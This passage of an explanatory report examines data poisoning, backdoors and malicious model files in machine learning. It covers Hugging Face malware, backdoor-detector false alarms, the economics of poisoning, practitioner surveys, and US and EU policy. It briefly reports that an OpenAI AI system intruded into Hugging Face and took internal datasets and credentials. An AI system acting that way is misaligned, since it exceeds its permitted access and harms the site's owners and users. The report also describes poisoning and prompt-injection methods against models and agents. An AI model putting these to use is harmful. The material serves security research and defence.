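A false answer does the same harm to someone who believes it whether the model found the claim through search or learned it in training, but the learned claim is harder to remove. An operator can block a list of domains from search in an afternoon, but may have to retrain a model to remove a claim from its weights. Blocking the domains also doesn't remove copies of the text already in a training dataset.

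### Malicious code in a model file

The evidence for malware in shared models is much firmer, because researchers have recovered samples from model-sharing sites. Some model files use a format called *pickle*, which can contain code as well as weights, and loading the file can run that code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counts a model as malicious if it performs dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running commands. Hugging Face scans newly published model files for unsafe uses of pickle and flags any it finds.

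*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 and analysed what 77,974 of them did when they ran. Its system flagged 23 as suspicious, or about one in 3,400. The actual number of malicious files could be lower, because some of the 23 may be harmless, or higher, because the study had to leave out the 10,815 files that needed other software to run.

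*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four samples of real malware in models. One opened a *reverse shell*, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's server so that the attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. The researchers reported all four samples to Hugging Face, which removed the reverse-shell model within two days. They also alerted Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's server. A model's popularity isn't much protection. According to Vectra AI, the repository in which researchers found malware in May 2026 was at the top of Hugging Face's trending list.

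A file like this can contain good weights. Copying them into a format that stores only numbers would remove the malware, but it would not remove a backdoor or a false fact like PoisonGPT's, because those are stored in the weights themselves.

Reese and colleagues make the same distinction. They say the models containing malicious code found so far showed how attackers could pass off harmful files as legitimate models, but didn't rely on hidden triggers. Malware could also be a first step towards poisoning. An attacker with a reverse shell on a developer's computer could edit training data or replace a weights file.

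Someone who broke into a model-hosting site could poison many models at once. In July 2026 an AI system from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by the Czech site natoaktual.cz. The intrusion was serious, but it would count as poisoning only if the intruder had changed training data or a model.

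### Scanning public models for backdoors

TrojAI's researchers also tried their detectors on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues report that these experiments "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date". This is the best public evidence, because the programme had spent years building and testing such detectors. But the finding covers only coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, so it does not rule out a single backdoored model that few people use.

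Such scans are hard to interpret because clean models can look poisoned. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) ran three detectors on 200 public models, half of which classified people by age and half by gender. All three detectors flagged the same three models as likely to contain backdoors. The paper leaves open whether someone planted these backdoors or they were natural flaws like those TrojAI found. The detectors' agreement doesn't settle this, because a natural flaw can mislead all of them in the same way.

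*SecurityNet* (2023) shows how misleading a single detector can be. The researchers checked public image classifiers that they assumed were clean, using Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the models trained on one set of small photographs and 13.7% of those trained on pictures of house numbers. The researchers inspected the supposed triggers by hand and concluded that all were false alarms.

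Two other methods in the same study raised no false alarms, but they examine individual inputs instead of the model, so they can find a backdoor only if an input contains the trigger.

TrojAI had similar trouble with models it had built itself. In nine of its first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly judged poisoned by at least half of the teams. NIST could count these as errors because it knew which models were clean. Nobody has that information about a stranger's model on Hugging Face. The strongest check would be to retrain the model on its original training data and see whether the suspicious behaviour returns, but many publishers don't release their data.

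### What a clean scan proves

Suppose somebody scans $N$ randomly chosen models and finds no backdoors. Let $\pi$ be the share of all models that are poisoned, and let $s$ be the detector's sensitivity, the share of poisoned models it catches. Each model then has a probability of $\pi s$ of producing a find. The probability that all $N$ models pass is

$$(1-\pi s)^N\approx e^{-N\pi s}.$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of $\pi$ at which this probability falls to 5%. If $\pi$ were any higher, a completely clean scan would be less likely than that. Solving $e^{-N\pi s}=0.05$ gives $N\pi s=\ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3, so

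$$\pi_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{Ns}.$$

With 1,000 models and a sensitivity of 60%, the bound is $3/600$, or 0.5%. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports 1,699,968 models on Hugging Face. A clean scan of 1,000 models would still be compatible with about 8,500 poisoned models on the site.

The table gives the bound for other values, with the corresponding number of Hugging Face models in brackets. All of these figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual scan:

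| Models scanned, none found | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 60% | Detector catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33% (5,700) | 0.5% (8,500) | 3% (51,000) |
| 10,000 | 0.033% (570) | 0.05% (850) | 0.3% (5,100) |
| 100,000 | 0.0033% (57) | 0.005% (85) | 0.03% (510) |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The calculation also has to include mistakes by the people who review the alarms. If a detector flags 80% of poisoned models but reviewers dismiss a quarter of those as natural flaws, the sensitivity of the whole process is only 60%. Reviewers are more likely to make this mistake when a scan produces many false alarms, because they get used to dismissing them.

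The weakest part of the calculation is $s$. Researchers measure it on backdoors they have planted themselves, and nobody knows its value for kinds they haven't thought of. A detector might catch 90% of backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase and none triggered by the topic of a conversation. A clean scan would then put a tight limit on fixed-phrase backdoors but wouldn't limit those triggered by topic.

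*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that, during development, missed evidence of backdoors in test versions of two language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1, when it used a simpler probing method. The scanner found the evidence only after it also tried the special tokens that these models reserve for purposes such as marking the parts of a conversation. The models had been requesting two harmless programs, a notepad and a calculator. The paper warns that removing a source of false alarms doesn't guarantee that a scanner will still catch unknown backdoors.

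The formula also gives every model equal weight. On a site where a few models get most of the downloads, one poisoned popular model could reach more people than thousands of obscure ones. Scanning the most popular models first would reduce that risk faster than scanning a random sample, but researchers would learn little about the rest of the site.

Even a scan of every model on the site could miss a few poisoned ones. If three models were poisoned and the detector had an independent 60% chance of catching each, the chance of missing all three would be $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. If only one were poisoned, the chance of missing it would be 40%.

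## Why have large-scale incidents been slow to appear?

The best-supported explanation for the lack of large incidents is that attackers usually have cheaper and faster options than poisoning. Poisoning is also slow and often fails, and until recently few important decisions depended on models that learned from data that strangers could change. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, though one that harmed thousands of organisations would be hard to hide. By 2026 poisoning had become easier in several ways, but the same changes made prompt injection, the main alternative, easier too.

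### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Where poisoning should appear first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Easier attacks pay better | Where poisoning is itself the easy option | Elaborate poisoning by people who could have used phishing |
| The result is too uncertain | Where attackers can test the result quickly | Attackers leave alone the models they can test at home |
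| Few important models learned from open data | In models trained on public data, after a delay | Years of exposure without incidents |
| Attacks happened unseen | In old data and models, once somebody searches them | Thorough searches that find nothing |

The spam attacks on Gmail are the clearest real case, but they don't help us choose between the explanations in the first three rows because they fit all three equally well. False labels cost almost nothing, spammers can send themselves a test message, and the filter is trained on data from strangers.

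### Easier attacks pay better

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers defeat machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the attacks researchers study. "Computing gradients" means optimising an attack mathematically, as Biggio and colleagues did against the support vector machine.

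In the slides of their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues describe searching the AI Incident Database for real incidents that used this kind of optimisation and finding none. They then got data from a security company whose phishing website detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that had been around for decades.

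In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A real criminal might well prefer the third-place team's result, because his time costs more than a few hundred queries. Researchers rarely count the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and those covered only expenses.

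All of this evidence is about evasion, not poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge its limits, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, claim more broadly that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks on a model. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues and one other paper as support, rather than incident counts. The claim is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that attackers prefer these methods to poisoning. The categories also overlap, since someone who breaks into a supplier can use that access to deliver a poisoned model.

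A better argument is that an attacker with enough access to poison data or a model can often use a simpler attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) discusses an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer. Anyone who can do that undetected could more easily change the patient's record. The same is true of a technician who considers poisoning a hospital's training data to harm one patient.

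Attackers who only want a model to give wrong answers can plant text for it to look up. In *Distributed Denial of Science (2026)*, researchers planted false data where AI research agents might find it. The attack fully succeeded in about half of the runs, or 59% counting partial successes. Some attacks failed only because the agents' searches missed the planted data. In *Poisoned Playbooks (2026)*, each misleading document took 30 to 60 minutes to write. Both papers call this poisoning, but the attacker needs no access to training and can see the result the same day.

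### A long wait for an uncertain result

Suppose a gang can run a phishing campaign every week. Each campaign costs \$1,000 and has a 30% chance of bringing in \$10,000, so the gang makes \$2,000 a week on average, or \$52,000 in six months. Poisoning a bank's fraud filter would cost \$5,000 and take the gang's full attention for those six months, with a 12% chance of success. To match phishing, a successful attack would have to bring in

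$$\frac{52{,}000+5{,}000}{0.12}=\$475{,}000.$$

If the gang can plant its examples in an afternoon and go on phishing while it waits, the attack only has to cover its own cost, and the required sum falls to about \$42,000. Delay therefore strongly deters only attacks that need constant work.

Lack of feedback may matter more. A phisher finds out within days which messages people clicked on. If a poisoning attack fails, the attacker usually can't tell whether a filter discarded the poisoned examples, clean data diluted them, or later training erased their effect. He can practise on a stand-in model, but he learns little from each real attempt. A defender can also undo months of the attacker's work at once. Raff and colleagues point out that a model's owner can return to a version of the data from before the attack.

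The difficulty of testing an attack in advance is a weak explanation for open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model, adds a backdoor and republishes it can test nearly everything beforehand except what users will do with it. TrojAI's researchers still found no coordinated attacks of this kind. Either their detectors missed the attacks, or attackers saw too little profit even when they could test the result.

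### Who was learning from open data?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems about what outsiders could access. Of these, 71.6% said nobody outside could access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, and the usual kind of backdoor attack requires both.

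Most published attacks assumed far more access. According to the same paper, 13 of 16 earlier poisoning studies and 20 of 32 backdoor studies had changed 10 to 30% of the training data. Few companies took a share of that size from public sources, and most of the others took either less or much more.

However, a company that closes its training data to outsiders may still collect that data from the web. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% used some, and about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. A company can also inherit a backdoor by fine-tuning a model that someone else trained, even if its own data is clean, and almost half of all participants (48.1%) fine-tuned such models.

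These figures support the idea that limited exposure protected many companies, at least against the attacks known at the time. They are less reassuring now that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. If a company takes 5% of its training data from the web, an attacker who needs to control 10% of the data cannot succeed that way, but one who needs 0.01% might. The survey also ran from April to July 2023 and left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the uses that have grown most since.

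Limited exposure doesn't fully explain why large incidents have been slow to appear either. Public image datasets were open to attack through expired domains for years, and Carlini and colleagues found nobody who had exploited this.

### What practitioners have noticed

Organisations worried about poisoning well before they had much experience of it. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, asked 28 organisations which attack would affect them most. Ten named poisoning and two named evasion with altered digital inputs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have influenced the answers. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

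Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but from their descriptions the researchers identified only five attacks on machine learning. Three were evasion and two (1.4% of participants) were poisoning. The remaining answers were too vague to classify, described data breaches, or had nothing to do with machine learning.

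One of the two poisoning reports says little more than that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. This was an insider attack with wrong labels, much simpler than the elaborate methods in the research literature.

The 139 respondents weren't a random sample. If they had been, two cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 5%. Grosse and colleagues recruited first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Such people probably know more about these attacks than most. Nine others looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to them. The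 researchers found participants for the 2023 survey in much the same way, through personal contacts, social media and Slack groups, and didn't pay participants in either survey.

The 1.4% also includes only attacks that somebody noticed. If participants noticed one attack in five, ten of the 139, or about 7%, would have experienced poisoning. Nobody knows what proportion of attacks they noticed, but there is reason to think it was low. In Kumar and colleagues' interviews, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

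Even people who notice a problem may not recognise it as an attack. One participant in the 2022 survey described a malware detector that got worse because a single family of malware was too common in its training data. The participant blamed a badly configured filter, probably correctly. But an attacker could have caused the same damage by flooding the detector with that family, and the model's behaviour alone wouldn't have shown which had happened.

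### Could a large attack stay hidden?

A company that suspects an attack has little guidance. According to *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, there are no clear ways to detect attacks on a model's integrity, identify who carried them out or repair the damage. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found no practical standards for reporting AI security incidents, although laws would soon require such reports. A company that finds poisoning may also prefer not to tell its customers.

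Suppose victims notice 20% of attacks, recognise a quarter of those as deliberate, and make a tenth of the recognised ones public. Each attack then has a 0.5% chance of becoming known. With $N$ independent attacks, the chance that the public hears of none is

$$(1-0.005)^N.$$

The chance that none of the attacks is publicly reported is 61% for 100 attacks, and it doesn't fall to 5% until there have been about 600. A lack of public reports would therefore be very weak evidence that nobody was attacking individual organisations.

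The lack of public reports is much better evidence against a large incident than against a small one. If one poisoned model harmed 1,000 organisations, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of discovering and publishing the attack, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. The victims' chances may not be independent, since they might all use the same inadequate test. A backdoor that nobody has triggered also does no harm yet, so no one has a reason to look for it. Even so, under-detection explains the lack of known small attacks better than the lack of known large ones.

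### What had changed by 2026

Writing 250 poisoned documents by hand would take 125 to 250 hours at the 30 to 60 minutes per document given in *Poisoned Playbooks*, but a language model can produce them in an afternoon. The harder part now is getting them past filters and into a training set.

Open-weight models have made testing easier for attackers, which removes much of the uncertainty that used to protect defenders. Users also have to trust more suppliers. But an attacker still has to persuade people to download his version, and his trigger still has to reach the copies they run.

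Language models that write code could make poisoning more profitable. A backdoored model might insert the same kind of security flaw into many customers' programs, and the attacker could later exploit any program that went into use without needing access to the model. Such a flaw would also be hard to tell from an ordinary programming mistake, so the attack could stay hidden for a long time. Code review and automated tests would catch some of the flaws.

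Agents that run commands or send messages act without a person who might have questioned a bad answer. This raises the value of backdoors and prompt injection equally, but prompt injection is still easier. The vulnerabilities in agent products that Pustozerova and colleagues list, including one in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, involve the agent's data, context and tools, not poisoned weights. So agents may lead to many more attacks on AI systems but not much more poisoning. That would change if developers found a reliable defence against prompt injection, because attackers would then have more reason to poison training data.

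### The 2025 guidance on AI data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published voluntary advice on protecting the data used in AI systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

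NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends some measures that would take opportunities away from attackers. Checking hashes would stop someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures. Developers could also accept a picture's caption only if it appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites. To make discovery more likely, the document advises that people sign their changes to a dataset and that developers keep a permanent record of every version. An insider could still add bad examples, but investigators could trace them to that person.

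The agencies accept that none of this solves the problem for web data. They describe filtering as a "best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly. They also suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify their models as free of *known* compromised data, which wouldn't cover undiscovered poisoning.

Some of the agencies' advice is poorly suited to low and slow attacks. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This can work against a false claim that competes with true ones, but it does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, as the 250-document study showed five months later.

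The other problem is how the agencies tell an attack from *drift*, the natural change in data over time. They say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable as a statement of odds, since drift is common and attacks are rare, but using it to decide what to investigate would help a patient attacker avoid detection. The recommended response to drift includes regular retraining on the latest data. In the fraud filter example, that data would include the gang's undisputed purchases, so the bank would respond to the apparent drift by training the filter on more poisoned data. It would do better to check where the new data came from before retraining.

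### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU has gone further and addressed poisoning in law. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A bank that automatically retrains its filter on whatever the filter accepts has such a loop.

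These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems for uses such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. Article 15 therefore can't explain why there have been few incidents so far, though some companies may already be preparing for it.

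It is also unclear how much the EU AI Act will change. The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of security and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. A narrow backdoor might survive even if a provider tested overall accuracy, filtered obvious outliers and signed its files.

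Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers to report serious incidents, which is more directly relevant to under-reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues say that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the requirements for high-risk systems come later. But a provider can report only what it has noticed, and slow poisoning may look like a run of ordinary errors. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If an attack starts in January and the provider becomes suspicious in October, logs kept for only six months go back to April. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that logs may expire before anyone recognises a gradual attack, and suggest that providers keep more than the law requires.

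### Overstated or merely early?

Raff and colleagues make the strongest case that the threat is overstated. They rate poisoning "unrealistic" or "impractical" for an average company, depending on how much the attacker knows. They looked for real cases, mostly in a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found no poisoning by an attacker with partial or minimal knowledge of the system. They think that signing each example together with its label and keeping old versions of the data would handle most of the risk.

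Their search left out attacks that people carried out without algorithms, such as the one on Tay. That makes sense for a study of algorithmic attacks, but crude manual attacks are the kind people have seen. Their near-zero probability for poisoning is also a judgement rather than a measurement, and they limit it to the average company.

Pustozerova and colleagues accept that such attacks are rare today, but think their potential impact justifies defences now, especially as agents become more capable and autonomous. On this view, the threat is still at an early stage. That is consistent with the falling cost of producing text and the growing exposure to public data, but it doesn't predict when attacks will become common, so people could make the same argument every year without being proved wrong.

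The two sides differ most over expensive defences. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$ but treats attacked inputs like any others. If a share $p$ of all predictions is under attack, and an attacker's success costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives a break-even loss of

$$z=\frac{rpA}{1-p+rp},$$

ignoring the extra cost of training. With $A=95\%$, $p=1\%$ and equal costs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points. If an attacker targets just one prediction in a million, but each success costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the answer is almost the same. A very low $p$ therefore doesn't settle the matter unless $r$ is modest too.

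Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting defence that GARD helped fund, lowers accuracy on small photographs by at least 20 points. If a model starts at 90% accuracy and one prediction in a million is under attack, losing 20 points is worthwhile only if each successful attack does about 290,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The ratio is unlikely to be nearly that high for a shop's fraud filter, but it might be for a system that helps select military targets.
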